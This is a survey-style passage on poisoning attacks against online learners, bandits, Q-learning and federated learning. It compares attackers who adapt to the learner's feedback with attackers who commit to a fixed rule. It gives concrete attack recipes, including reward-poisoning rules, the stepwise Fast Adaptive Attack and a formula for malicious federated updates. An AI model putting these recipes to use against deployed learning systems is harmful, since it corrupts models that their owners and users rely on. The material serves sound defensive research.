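The committed attacker shifts the average estimate in proportion to its share of the data, so the squared error it causes is proportional to the square of that share. The adaptive attacker amplifies errors that chance has already produced, so its damage is roughly proportional to its share. The committed attacker would need to control about 10% of the data to do as much damage as the adaptive attacker does with 5%.

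The adaptive attacker only needs to know which side of zero the estimate is on. If it guessed the side correctly 75% of the time, whatever the size of the estimate, it would still add almost twice as much error as the committed attacker. It also doesn't need to plan because, unlike in the cluster experiment, a larger push carries no extra penalty, and moving the estimate farther from zero now never makes later attacks less effective.

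The learner can make feedback less useful to the attacker by taking smaller steps. With the rule $\theta \leftarrow 0.99\,\theta + 0.01\,z$, the adaptive attacker adds only about one and a half times as much error as the committed one, because the estimate fluctuates less and so gives the attacker less to exploit. But the estimate also takes longer to adjust when the true mean changes.

Bose and colleagues analyse the same update rule and kind of poisoning, and compute a certificate, which is a proven upper bound on the damage.

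### Inferring the parameters from the outputs

Companies rarely show outsiders the live parameters of an online learner. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests how much that secrecy protects image classifiers that keep adjusting to the unlabelled pictures their users submit. The gray-box attacker knows the architecture and the original parameters, which are often public, but not the current parameters or other users' pictures. It submits poisoned pictures, records the model's answers and trains a surrogate model to reproduce them. It then uses the surrogate to design the next batch of poisoned pictures.

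This attack did about as much damage as one designed using the model's live parameters. Su and colleagues call the attacker gray-box, but it receives feedback in every round, so it is adaptive. Their result shows that an attacker can use the model's answers in place of its parameters, but not that it could succeed without feedback. In *FedPoisonTTP*, the white-box attacker did better than one with a surrogate model, but it could also see other users' inputs.

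Some of the learners Su and colleagues tested were naturally harder to poison. They ignored inputs on which the model was unsure, averaged their parameters over time, or occasionally reset some parameters to their original values. An attacker can partly get around the first of these measures by designing poison that makes the model confidently wrong.

### Filters that move with the model

Many online learners discard examples that look too unusual. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studied a detector that keeps a running average of network traffic. The detector flags anything farther than a distance $r$ from that average and learns from the rest. To get a particular piece of malicious traffic accepted, the attacker sends points on the edge of the accepted region, on the side closest to that traffic. Each point moves the average, and the accepted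 region moves with it.

If the newest point always has weight $1/n$, each poisoned point moves the average by $r/n$. With $n = 1{,}000$ and no other traffic, moving it by $3r$ takes 3,000 points and moving it by $10r$ takes 10,000. If the detector weights all past and new points equally, each new point moves the average less than the one before. Starting from 1,000 clean points, the attacker then needs about 19,000 points to move the average by $3r$ and about 22 million to move it by $10r$. This detector is much harder to poison, but it adapts very slowly when normal traffic changes.

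Honest traffic limits the attack on a detector that forgets. Suppose the attacker sends a share $\nu$ of the traffic and the filter accepts all the honest traffic. The attacker pushes the average outward with strength $\nu r$, while honest traffic pulls an average displaced by $c$ back with strength $(1-\nu)c$. The two balance when

$$c = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}\, r,$$

which is only about $0.05r$ if the attacker sends 5% of the traffic. Kloft and Laskov proved that limiting the attacker's share, or the false alarms the attack may cause, puts a ceiling on its progress however long it continues.

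The attacker is assumed to always know the current average, because it can eavesdrop on the same traffic. This knowledge matters when other people's traffic moves the filter unpredictably. An attacker who chooses its points in advance must either keep them well inside the filter's expected edge, where they do less damage, or risk rejection.

### Filters set on clean data

A defender can keep the filter's edge from moving by setting the filter once, on data the attacker cannot tamper with. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, compared such filters on binary classifiers, against attackers who knew the filter. They first considered an attacker who sees the whole stream, can insert poison anywhere and wants the final classifier to have particular parameters. They found conditions under which a simple attack reaches those parameters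 quickly, and others under which no amount of poison is enough.

A filter that only limits the overall size of an example always allows the quick attack. The most effective filter, Slab, draws a line between the averages of the two classes and measures how far an example is from its class's average along that line. In tests, it could stop the attacks while accepting 70% to 80% of the clean examples.

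In a more realistic test, the attacker saw only past examples, controlled 10% of the stream at random positions, and used the model's current parameters to design each poisoned example. The filter now had to leave the learner enough clean data to recover from the poison. Thresholds that kept 70% or 90% of the examples usually gave the lowest error, because stricter filters slowed learning too much and looser ones let the poison take effect too quickly.

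How easily a classifier recovers also depends on the task. Wang and colleagues proved this with two artificial tasks, each with one poisoned example for every ten clean ones. In the first, a single feature determines the class, so the learner can get the whole rule from any clean example, and the attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of the clean examples. The second has 10,000 features, and each clean example is informative about only one of them. There the attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples. In their experiments, error rates were also much higher on film reviews than on a simple set of breast cancer measurements.

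A learner may recover completely if attacks become rarer over time. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) considers a learner that receives a series of tasks and checks them against one another. The learner converges on the right answer if the number of poisoned tasks grows more slowly than the total, for example if 10 of the first 100 tasks are poisoned but only 100 of the first 10,000. This condition is not met if the attacker always poisons 5% of the data, as in the running-average example.

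### When the defender adjusts too

All these filters follow a rule fixed at the start. *Interactive Trimming against Evasive Online Data Manipulation Attacks* (Fu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) lets the defender change its filter in response to the attacker. In each round, the defender, who collects the data, discards values above a threshold, and the attacker chooses how extreme to make its poison. The attacker knows the previous threshold, and both sides can measure the quality of the collected data.

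Fu and colleagues expect both sides to be aggressive if the game lasts a single round. The attacker sends extreme values, and the collector trims heavily, removing the poison along with a lot of honest data. Both would do better with mild poison and light trimming. If the game continues indefinitely, the collector can encourage this by threatening to trim heavily in future.

Their "tit-for-tat" collector trims lightly until the data quality drops too far, then trims heavily for ever. Suppose the attacker gains $g$ in each round if it is aggressive and $g - \delta$ if it holds back. Let $d$ be the value it places on the next round relative to the current one, and $p$ the chance that aggression goes unnoticed. Holding back is worth $(g-\delta)/(1-d)$ in total, and aggression is worth $g/(1-dp)$. The attacker therefore holds back if

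$$\delta < \frac{d(1-p)}{1-dp}\, g.$$

With $d = 0.9$ and aggression going unnoticed half the time ($p = 0.5$), the attacker will give up as much as 82% of its gain per round. That limit falls to 47% if aggression goes unnoticed 90% of the time, and to zero if the collector never notices.

Random variation in the data can trigger the permanent penalty by mistake, so Fu and colleagues also tested an "elastic" collector. It moves its threshold each round in proportion to how extreme the last poison was, while the attacker responds to the last threshold. In the version with the stronger response, a nominal threshold at the 95th percentile settles at about the 92nd, with the poison just below the 91st, so the poison still gets through but is milder.

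When poison made up 40% of the data, a classifier had 95.5% accuracy with no filter, 94.9% and 95.1% with two fixed thresholds, 96.1% with tit-for-tat, and 95.6% and 95.7% with two elastic versions. Without poison, it had 96.8%. The dataset had only 600 examples, so these differences come from a few examples. The comparison also favours tit-for-tat and the elastic versions, because the attacker facing them followed the restrained strategy that the theory recommends, while the attacker facing one of the fixed thresholds placed its poison just below that threshold.

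The threat of heavier trimming deters only an attacker who values future rounds. If both sides know which round is the last, the attacker has no reason to hold back in it. Restraint in the round before then earns no reward, and the same reasoning removes the incentive from every earlier round. Wang and Chaudhuri's semi-online attacker, who cares only about the classifier at the end of the stream, would lose nothing by attacking aggressively at that point.

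## Learners that choose actions and learn from rewards

A news site that tests headlines gets click data only for the headlines it shows. It shows one, records whether the reader clicks, and uses the result to choose the next. The learner's current estimates therefore determine which data it collects, whereas the online learners in the previous section received new examples regardless of their parameters. An attacker who changes the estimates also changes what the learner can find out later.

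The simplest problem of this kind is the multi-armed bandit. The learner has $K$ options, called arms, each with an unknown average reward. In each of $T$ rounds it picks an arm and sees a reward from that arm only. Its regret is the reward it loses by not picking the best arm every time.

One standard method, ε-greedy, picks an arm at random with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the arm with the highest average reward so far. Another, UCB (upper confidence bound), adds a bonus to each arm's average, larger for arms it has tried less often, and picks the arm with the highest total. Without an attacker, UCB's regret grows only logarithmically with $T$, as does ε-greedy's if ε shrinks at the right rate.

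### Before or after the choice

*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) introduced an adversary who must act before the learner chooses an action. Each round goes as follows.

1. The learner sets a probability of picking each arm.
2. Every arm produces a reward.
3. The adversary, who knows the past, the probabilities and the new rewards, alters the rewards of any arms it likes.
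4. The learner draws an arm and sees that arm's altered reward.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) studied an attacker who sees which arm the learner picks before altering the reward. Researchers now call this attacker "strong" and one who must act before seeing the choice "weak". Both know the full history of earlier rounds, so they differ only in whether they see the current choice.

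Real attacks can combine choices made before the learner acts with choices made after. In click fraud, one of Lykouris and colleagues' examples, a bot makes searches that bring up a competitor's advertisement and does not click on it, which makes the advertisement look unpopular. The bot must search before it knows which advertisement will appear, but it decides whether to click after seeing the result.

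The two models also count the adversary's spending differently. If $r_t(a)$ is the true reward of arm $a$ in round $t$, $r'_t(a)$ the altered one and $a_t$ the arm the learner picks, the totals are

$$C_{\text{weak}} = \sum_t \max_a |r'_t(a) - r_t(a)|, \qquad C_{\text{strong}} = \sum_t |r'_t(a_t) - r_t(a_t)|.$$

Seeing the learner's choice helps the strong adversary only by reducing how much it must alter rewards in total. The weak adversary can make the learner see exactly the same rewards by altering each arm's reward in advance, as the strong adversary would if the learner picked that arm. But the weak adversary's total then includes alterations to arms that the learner does not pick.

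Suppose arm A has an average reward of 0.6 and arm B 0.5. The learner plays 10,000 rounds with ε fixed at 2%, and the attacker lowers A's rewards by 0.2 so that B looks better. Once the learner prefers B, it picks A only in half of its random rounds, or about 100 times. The strong adversary alters only those 100 rewards, a total change of 20. The weak adversary cannot tell in advance which rounds those will be, so it has to lower A's reward in all 10,000, a total change of 2,000. In both cases, the learner picks B about 9,900 times and loses 0.1 each time, for a regret of about 990, compared with about 10 without the attack.

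The weak adversary's disadvantage comes entirely from the learner's randomness. If the learner tried A in every hundredth round on a fixed schedule, the weak adversary could alter A's reward in just those rounds and would also need a corruption budget of only 20. UCB makes no random choices, so it lacks this protection.

### Cheap attacks on standard learners

Jun and colleagues' attacker wants the learner to pick one particular poor arm, the target, almost all the time, and does not know the arms' true average rewards. The attacker does not change the target's rewards. When the learner picks any other arm, the attacker subtracts just enough from the reward to keep that arm's average safely below the target's. Raising the target's rewards would also work, but the attacker would then have to change rewards in nearly every round, because the learner would nearly always pick the target.

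In one simulation, ε-greedy picked the worse of two arms in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack and in 6 without it. UCB picked the worse arm in all but 2 of 10 million rounds under attack and in 156 without it. The total amount by which the attacker changed the rewards grew only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

The attacker needs to alter few rewards when the learner has low regret. After the alterations, the learner faces an ordinary problem in which the target arm looks best, so it soon stops trying the other arms. The attacker alters rewards only when the learner tries one of those other arms. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) states the general rule that if a learner's regret without an attack is $R_T$, a strong adversary with a budget proportional to $R_T$ can make the learner's regret grow in proportion to $T$.

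Attacking UCB requires even less total change to the rewards than attacking ε-greedy. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) presents an attack on UCB whose total change grows with $\sqrt{\log T}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds, and proves that no attack can do much better. The bonus for an arm that UCB has tried $N$ times is $3\sigma\sqrt{\log T / N}$, where $\sigma$ measures the noise in the rewards. With $\sigma = 0.1$, $N = 1$ and 10 million rounds, the bonus is only about 1.2, so one early reduction somewhat larger than that can keep UCB from trying the arm again. ε-greedy keeps trying every arm at random, so the attacker has to keep changing rewards, and Zuo proved that the total change must grow with $\log T$. These attacks assume that the attacker can change a reward by any amount, which is impossible when the reward is a click worth 0 or 1.

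### Learners that resist

Lykouris and colleagues designed a learner that uses randomness to resist the weak adversary. It runs several copies of a method that gradually eliminates poor arms. The learner consults the slower copies less often, at random, so each of them sees only a small share of the corrupted rewards, and a slow copy can overrule a fast one. This is the same subsampling idea that protects a learner from an attacker who has seen its training data. Apart from an extra logarithmic factor, the expected regret is at most proportional to

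$$\sum_{a \ne a^*} \frac{KC + \log T}{\Delta_a},$$

where $a^*$ is the best arm, $\Delta_a$ is how much worse arm $a$ is on average, and $C$ is the weak adversary's total. The learner does not need to know $C$. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) credits Zimmert and Seldin with a better bound from 2021, $C + \sum \log T / \Delta_a$, in which each unit of corruption adds only about one unit of regret.

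The strong adversary can cause $K$ times as much loss with each unit of its budget. Wang and colleagues analysed a learner that knows the budget $C$ and allows for the worst case. After $N$ tries of an arm, the adversary can have shifted the arm's average reward by at most $C/N$, so the learner needs about $C/\Delta_a$ tries before it can safely reject the arm. Each try loses $\Delta_a$, so the learner loses about $C$ per arm and $KC$ in total. Wang and colleagues also proved that no learner can avoid a loss of this order.

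A learner that doesn't know the budget does worse still. In that case, Wang and colleagues' method has a regret of about $\sqrt{KT} + KC^2$, so a budget of about $\sqrt{T}$ is enough to make its regret grow linearly with $T$. The weak adversary needs a budget proportional to $T$ to do this to the best learners. Wang and colleagues also proved that no learner can combine regret logarithmic in $T$ with a penalty that is any fixed power of $C$. Another defence is to check some of the rewards, as in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (2021).

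Many learners make the problem worse when they correct for rare choices. If a learner picks an action only 1% of the time, it may count each reward from that action 100 times to make up for the rounds in which it saw none. The strong adversary can wait until the learner picks that action, when the same change to the reward has 100 times the effect on the learner's estimate. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) presents a learner that limits how far any one reward can move its estimates. It works even if the true rewards change from round to round, provided that they depend linearly on $d$ features of the action and the learner knows the adversary's budget.

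The best possible regret, up to logarithmic factors, is now known to be $d\sqrt{T} + \sqrt{d}\,C$ against the weak adversary and $d\sqrt{T} + dC$ against the strong one, with $C$ measured differently for each. With 100 features, each unit of corruption therefore adds about 10 units of regret under the weak adversary and 100 under the strong one. Di and Gu's method for large or continuous sets of actions achieves this bound but requires too much computation to be practical.

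How much an attacker gains by watching also depends on which attacks the learner's designers prepared for. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2025) describes a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, trained to play bandits by reading its past choices and rewards. One version was trained against attackers who always add the same amount to a given arm's reward, and another against attackers who also respond to the history of play. The table gives the average regret over 500 rounds with five arms, when the attacker could alter a random 40% of the rewards. Thompson sampling is a standard method that picks each arm with a probability equal to its chance of being the best one.

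| Learner | No attack | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 9.1 | 94.3 | 104.2 |
| Transformer trained against fixed attacks | 13.8 | 22.8 | 88.1 |
| Transformer trained against adaptive attacks | 21.3 | 38.0 | 37.1 |

The fixed attack did so much damage to Thompson sampling that adapting it added little, and that small gain could easily be due to chance. Adapting the attack made a large difference against the learner that had trained only on fixed attacks. The adaptive attacker saw the learner's choices and the true rewards, but not the learner's parameters.

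### Reading a learner's value table

In a bandit, a choice affects only the current reward. Many learners also have to consider where an action will take them, as a robot or a game-playing program does. Q-learning, a standard method for such problems, keeps a table with an entry $Q(s, a)$ for every state $s$ and action $a$. The entry estimates the total future reward from taking that action in that state and acting as well as possible afterward. After moving from $s$ to $s'$ and receiving a reward $r$, the learner updates one entry:

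$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big(r + \delta + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and $\delta$ is the attacker's change to the reward. The table holds all of the learner's parameters.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, compared two kinds of attacker who both know the environment and the algorithm and may change each reward by at most $\Delta$. The non-adaptive attacker chooses each change by a fixed rule based only on the state, the action and the next state, while the adaptive attacker also uses the learner's current Q-table. Both want the learner to prefer certain actions in certain target states, and an attack is measured by how many steps it takes until the learner does so in all of them.

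The main example is a row of five states with a goal at the right end. Each move gives a reward of -0.1, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. The best policy is always to move right. The attacker wants the learner to move right in every state except the leftmost, where it should keep moving left into the wall.

Very small changes to the rewards cannot achieve this. If the attacker adds $\Delta$ at every step, a table entry rises in the long run by

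$$\Delta + \gamma\Delta + \gamma^2\Delta + \dots = \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma},$$

and no attack can raise or lower an entry by more. To reverse the learner's preference between two actions whose true values differ by $g$, the attacker has to raise one and lower the other by at least $g$ in total. This is impossible if $\Delta < (1-\gamma)g/2$.

With $\gamma = 0.9$, as in the experiments, going straight to the goal from the left-hand end of the row takes four moves and is worth about 0.385. Hitting the wall first is worth $-0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.385 \approx 0.247$, so $g \approx 0.139$. No attack works in the long run if $\Delta$ is below $0.1 \times 0.139 / 2 \approx 0.0069$. Zhang and colleagues calculate two such limits, $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, which are equal on this row. Below $\Delta_1$, the learner ends up with the best policy despite the attack. Below $\Delta_2$, the attacker cannot enforce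 its target policy, although it might still do some harm.

They also proved that a fixed rule always succeeds eventually if $\Delta$ is above

$$\Delta_3 = \frac{1+\gamma}{2}\, g,$$

where $g$ is now the largest such difference in any target state. On the row this is 0.132. The rule replaces the true rewards with ones for which the target policy is the best policy, and the learner then learns that policy as it would any other. With $\Delta = 0.2$, their fixed rule took an average of 9,430 steps.

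### Leading the learner to states it rarely visits

The fixed rule is slow because the learner updates the table entry for a state and action only when it takes that action in that state. The attacker needs the learner to learn something at the left-hand end, but the learner learns to go right from both the true rewards and the altered ones.

Suppose the learner starts next to the goal and already moves right whenever it acts deliberately. With ε at 10% and two possible actions, it moves left only 5% of the time. Let $d_j$ be the expected number of steps it takes to get from $j$ moves left of the start to $j+1$. Then

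$$d_0 = 20, \qquad d_j = 20 + 19\, d_{j-1},$$

because each failed attempt to go left sends the learner back a step, and it has to regain that ground before it can try again. (At the start, a failed attempt means reaching the goal and starting again.) Adding these up gives the expected time to the left-hand end.

| States in the row, including the goal | Moves from the start to the left-hand end | Expected steps |
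|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 20 |
| 4 | 2 | 420 |
| 5 | 3 | 8,040 |
| 6 | 4 | 152,840 |

The covering time is the time a learner takes to try every action in every state. On this row, it grows exponentially, by a factor of about 19 for each extra state.

Zhang and colleagues' Fast Adaptive Attack avoids the wait by making the learner want to go left first. It deals with the target states one at a time, starting with those farthest from the start:

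1. It works out the quickest route to the current target state.
2. Whenever the learner takes a step along that route, the attack raises the reward just enough to put that action at the top of its state's entries in the table. If the learner takes any other action, the attack lowers the reward until that action falls below the right one.
3. When the learner arrives, the attack teaches it the target action in the same way.
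4. It moves on to the next target state and leaves the finished ones unchanged.

On the row, the learner goes to the left-hand end, learns to hit the wall there, and then learns to go right in each remaining state, from left to right. The order matters because if the attack taught the learner to go right in the second state from the left before teaching it what to do at the left-hand end, the learner would turn back at that second state whenever it followed its table.

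With $\Delta = 1$, the attack took an average of 30.4 steps, compared with 9,430 for the fixed rule with $\Delta = 0.2$. An improved version, which Zhang and colleagues found by using reinforcement learning to refine it, took 13. If $\Delta$ is large enough that the limit never gets in the way, the expected cost is at most

$$\frac{|A|}{1-\varepsilon}\,\Big(k\,H\,|S| \;+\; D\,(|A|/\varepsilon)^{k}\Big),$$

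where $k$ is the number of target states, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $H$ is the longest possible episode, and $D$ is the expected time to travel between the two states that are hardest to get between. In a grid, $D$ grows no faster than the square of the number of states. The whole bound is then polynomial in $|S|$, as long as $k$ grows no faster than the logarithm of $|S|$ and $H$ no faster than $|S|$ itself.

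### How far the exponential claim holds

Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that non-adaptive attacks "require exponential steps", but their proof for such attacks gives only upper limits on one of them. They constructed a fixed rule and showed that the number of steps it needs is at most proportional to the fifth power of the covering time, which is at most exponential in the number of states. These limits do not prove that the attack must be slow, and they do not apply to other fixed rules.

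A better fixed rule might be much faster on the row. The learner in the experiments starts with a table of zeros, so if a rule made every reward negative, including the one at the goal, actions the learner had already tried would look worse than untried ones. This could lead it to the left-hand end early on.

The experiments give some support to the broader claim. Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to search for the best fixed rule on rows of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 12 states, with $\Delta = 2$. The cost of the best rule found grew roughly exponentially, while that of the Fast Adaptive Attack grew linearly. However, the search may have missed better rules. The same search, run from scratch for adaptive attacks, never achieved all the target actions on rows of 6 and 12 states, although the Fast Adaptive Attack shows that good adaptive attacks exist. They also started the adaptive search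 from a hand-built attack, but gave the search for fixed rules no such help.

Their non-adaptive attacker is also weaker than one who plans the whole attack in advance, because its rule never changes with time. A planner could reward moves to the left for the first few hundred steps, then teach the learner to hit the wall, then reverse its moves in the other states one by one. Each scheduled stage could last long enough that the learner would almost certainly complete it. The plan uses no feedback from the table and should avoid the exponential wait on the row, though it would waste some time whenever the learner finished a stage early.

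An adaptive attacker does not have to read the table either. Every update is a fixed calculation from the states, actions and rewards, which the attacker already sees. If it also knows the starting table and the learner's settings, it can maintain an exact copy. In that case, hiding the table would not slow the Fast Adaptive Attack. The study shows the value of responding to the learner's history, which the attacker can do with or without access to the parameters.

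The faster attack also requires larger changes to the reward. On the five-state row, the Fast Adaptive Attack needed $\Delta = 1$ for its guarantee, which is as large as the reward at the goal and more than seven times the 0.132 that is enough for the fixed rule. When Zhang and colleagues limited both kinds of attack to $\Delta = 0.1$, the adaptive attacks were no faster than the fixed rules. The experiments also used a step size of 0.9, which lets one reward nearly overwrite a table entry. Moving an entry by 0.5 in one step requires changing the reward by about 0.56 at that step size, but by 50 at a step size of 0.01.

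The bound also grows with the number of target states. With two actions and ε at 10%, each additional target state multiplies the part of the bound that contains $D$ by 20. The bound may be far too pessimistic, since the measured cost grew only linearly for the attacker on the row, even though that attacker has a target action in every state.

The exponential wait also depends on what counts as success. From the start of the row, the target policy goes right and reaches the left-hand end only by accident, so the slow part of the attack concerns a state that the finished learner hardly ever visits. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) requires the learner to match the target policy only in states which that policy visits. Its attacker changes rewards according to the state and action, without reading the learner's parameters, and only when the learner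 departs from the target policy. Any learner whose regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes will then depart from the policy in a shrinking share of episodes, and the total amount by which the attacker changes rewards will also grow more slowly than the number of episodes.

This works only in some environments. For rewards that depend linearly on features of the state and action, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give a test that the attacker can use to check whether any suitable set of altered rewards exists. If none does, at least one standard learner resists every attack whose total change to the rewards grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The environment itself may therefore give the learner some protection, whatever the attacker can see.

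### Attacks on deep reinforcement learning

A deep reinforcement learner replaces the table with a neural network, whose parameters an outsider usually cannot read or copy exactly. Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave their attacker no knowledge of the algorithm, the network or the environment's rules. It sees only the current state, action and reward. The attack subtracts a penalty proportional to the distance between the learner's action and the target action:

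$$\delta = -\Delta \cdot d\big(a, \pi^{\dagger}(s)\big),$$

where $\pi^{\dagger}(s)$ is the target action in state $s$ and $d$ is a distance between 0 and 1. Xu and Singh call this the "adaptive target attack", but the rule is fixed, so Zhang and colleagues would call it non-adaptive.

They tested it on two standard simulations, one of a car that has to build up speed to climb out of a valley and one of a two-legged running robot. With large enough penalties, the learners learned to choose actions close to the targets. The effect could outlast the attacker's budget, because by then the learner seldom tried other actions and was slow to learn that they no longer brought a penalty. A rival attack that also rewarded the target actions did worse on the same budget, because it had to use some of that budget at every step and ran out early, which left the learner plenty of time to correct its mistake.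 Jun and colleagues' bandit attacker lowers the other arms' rewards for the same reason.

Other attackers respond to how well the learner is doing. In *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), the victim is a learner that controls equipment in a wireless network. When the learner's recent rewards are high, the attacker reverses their sign or shrinks them, so that the learner comes to treat good actions as bad ones. The attacker needs only a record of recent rewards to decide when to act, although the study assumes it also knows the environment and the learning algorithm. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues' black-box attacker starts with less knowledge, so it estimates a simplified model of the environment from observations and uses that model to design altered rewards. They tested this version only by experiment, since their guarantees assume that the attacker knows the environment.

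Zhang and colleagues cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that talked to people on Twitter in 2016, as a real example of the threat they study. Shortly after its release, a group of users deliberately got it to make misogynistic and racist remarks. This may not have been reward poisoning, and some of it may not have involved learning at all. Microsoft did not publish a technical account of how Tay learned from conversations, and there is no public evidence that it had a reward signal for users to manipulate. Some of the offensive posts were reportedly just Tay repeating text on request. The users could read each reply before writing their next message, which gave them some feedback, but they could not see Tay's parameters.

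## Federated learning, where every participant sees the model

In federated learning, many participants train one model together without handing over their data. The participants may be millions of phones, or a few dozen banks or hospitals. Google trains its Gboard keyboard this way, and each phone that takes part receives a copy of the model's current parameters. Because a malicious participant receives the parameters too, researchers have mostly varied whether it also knows what the honest participants send and how the server combines what it receives.

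### One round of training

Each round has three steps:

1. The server picks some of the participants and sends them the current parameters $\theta_{t-1}$.
2. Participant $i$ trains the model on its own data and returns an update $u_i$, the difference between its new parameters and the ones it received.
3. The server merges the $n$ updates with a combining rule $A$ and sets $\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + A(u_1, \dots, u_n)$.

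A malicious participant can therefore respond to the parameters in every round it joins, as in the dynamic game. It also learns something about the others. If $A$ is a plain average, participant 1 can compare two successive models and work out the average of everyone else's updates:

$$\frac{n(\theta_t - \theta_{t-1}) - u_1}{n-1}.$$

But it can do this only after the round has ended. When it sends its own update, it does not know what the others will send.

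With plain averaging, one participant can shift the result by any amount. If four participants want to change a parameter by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and a fifth sends 100, the average is 20.84. The median is 1.1, and so is the trimmed mean, which here drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Another robust rule, Krum, adopts the single update closest to its neighbours. An attacker facing such rules has to keep its updates near the honest ones, so it helps to know what the honest updates are.

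### What the other participants send

*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) is an early comparison of a full-knowledge attacker, which saw every participant's data and update, with a partial-knowledge attacker, which saw only those on the devices it controlled and had to estimate the rest. Each controlled 20 of 100 participants. In each round, the attacker worked out which way each parameter would move without an attack and pushed it the other way. Against the trimmed mean, for example, the partial-knowledge attacker sent values three to four standard deviations from its own devices' average, probably beyond the most extreme honest value. It guessed the direction of movement correctly for 76% of a neural network's parameters.

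The table gives the resulting error rates on handwritten digits.

| Model and combining rule | No attack | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, Krum | 11% | 75% | 77% |
| Neural network, median | 6% | 28% | 32% |
| Neural network, trimmed mean | 6% | 14% | 23% |
| Logistic regression (a simpler classifier), trimmed mean | 12% | 23% | 52% |

Seeing the honest participants' updates let the attacker do much more damage against the trimmed mean, but made little difference against Krum, where an attacker with partial knowledge already did severe damage. Knowing the aggregation rule also helped the attacker. On the simpler classifier, an attack designed for the trimmed mean raised the error under the median from 13% to 20% and had no effect on Krum.

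*Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) varied both kinds of knowledge to compare four attackers. All four saw the shared model and controlled 20% of the participants. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each attacker's strongest attack removed.

| Dataset and rule | Knows rule and updates | Knows rule only | Knows updates only | Knows neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
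| CIFAR-10, Krum | 43.6 | 43.1 | 30.1 | 30.2 |
| CIFAR-10, trimmed mean | 45.8 | 45.0 | 41.6 | 38.7 |
| CIFAR-10, median | 40.9 | 39.1 | 39.6 | 39.5 |
| FEMNIST, Krum | 30.0 | 2.9 | 9.8 | 8.0 |

On CIFAR-10, seeing the honest updates barely helped an attacker who knew the rule, because the participants' data all came from the same distribution and the attacker's own devices produced updates much like everyone else's. In FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, each participant has one person's handwriting, so the updates differ far more, and against Krum the attacker needed to see them. In the last row, an attacker who knew only the rule seems to do worse than one who knew nothing. An attacker can always ignore what it knows, so the tailored attack must have been a poor choice there.

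*On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) uses "partial knowledge" differently from Fang and colleagues. Here, the term describes an attacker who knows how many honest participants there are but cannot see what they upload. A "local-knowledge" attacker knows neither, and has to use the loss on its own devices as a proxy for the loss across all participants.

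These early attackers read the parameters in every round but did not plan across rounds. *PoisonedFL* (2024) identified this as a weakness, because malicious participants who agree within a round may still push the model in inconsistent directions from one round to the next. The greedy attacker in online learning had a similar weakness and achieved little, although it could also read everything.

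More recently, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, replaced knowledge of the honest updates with feedback. Each malicious device works alone, without knowing the combining rule or contacting any other device. It computes an honest update $u$ from its own data and then sends

$$u - \mu \frac{u}{\|u\|},$$

which moves the update a distance $\mu$ in the opposite direction. To choose $\mu$, it looks at how far the shared model has moved in past rounds, since the server must have accepted steps of about that size. For each parameter it takes the median past movement plus four times the median deviation from it, and $\mu$ is the length of the resulting list of numbers. If a model with one parameter had moved by 2, 3, 3, 4 and 9, the median would be 3, the median deviation 1, and $\mu$ would be 7.

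With 20% of participants malicious, this attack cut accuracy on handwritten digits by 12 to 15 points under the median, the trimmed mean and a variant of Krum. Fang and colleagues' attack, which knows the rule and pools the malicious devices' updates, did better against the trimmed mean, cutting accuracy by 21 points. Against four newer defences, the lone devices cut accuracy by 79 to 81 points, while the best rival attack, which also pooled updates, cut it by 24 to 35. Extra knowledge cannot have made the rival attacks weaker, so the difference must come from how the attacks were designed. The results still show that an attacker can learn most of what it needs to know about the other participants from a sequence of shared models.

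### Poisoned data and altered updates

All these attackers write their updates themselves, which NIST calls model poisoning. A data poisoner can only change the examples on a device, which then computes its update as usual. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with the function $\max(x, y)$. Its gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, so no data can produce a gradient of 50, but an attacker who controls the device can send 50.

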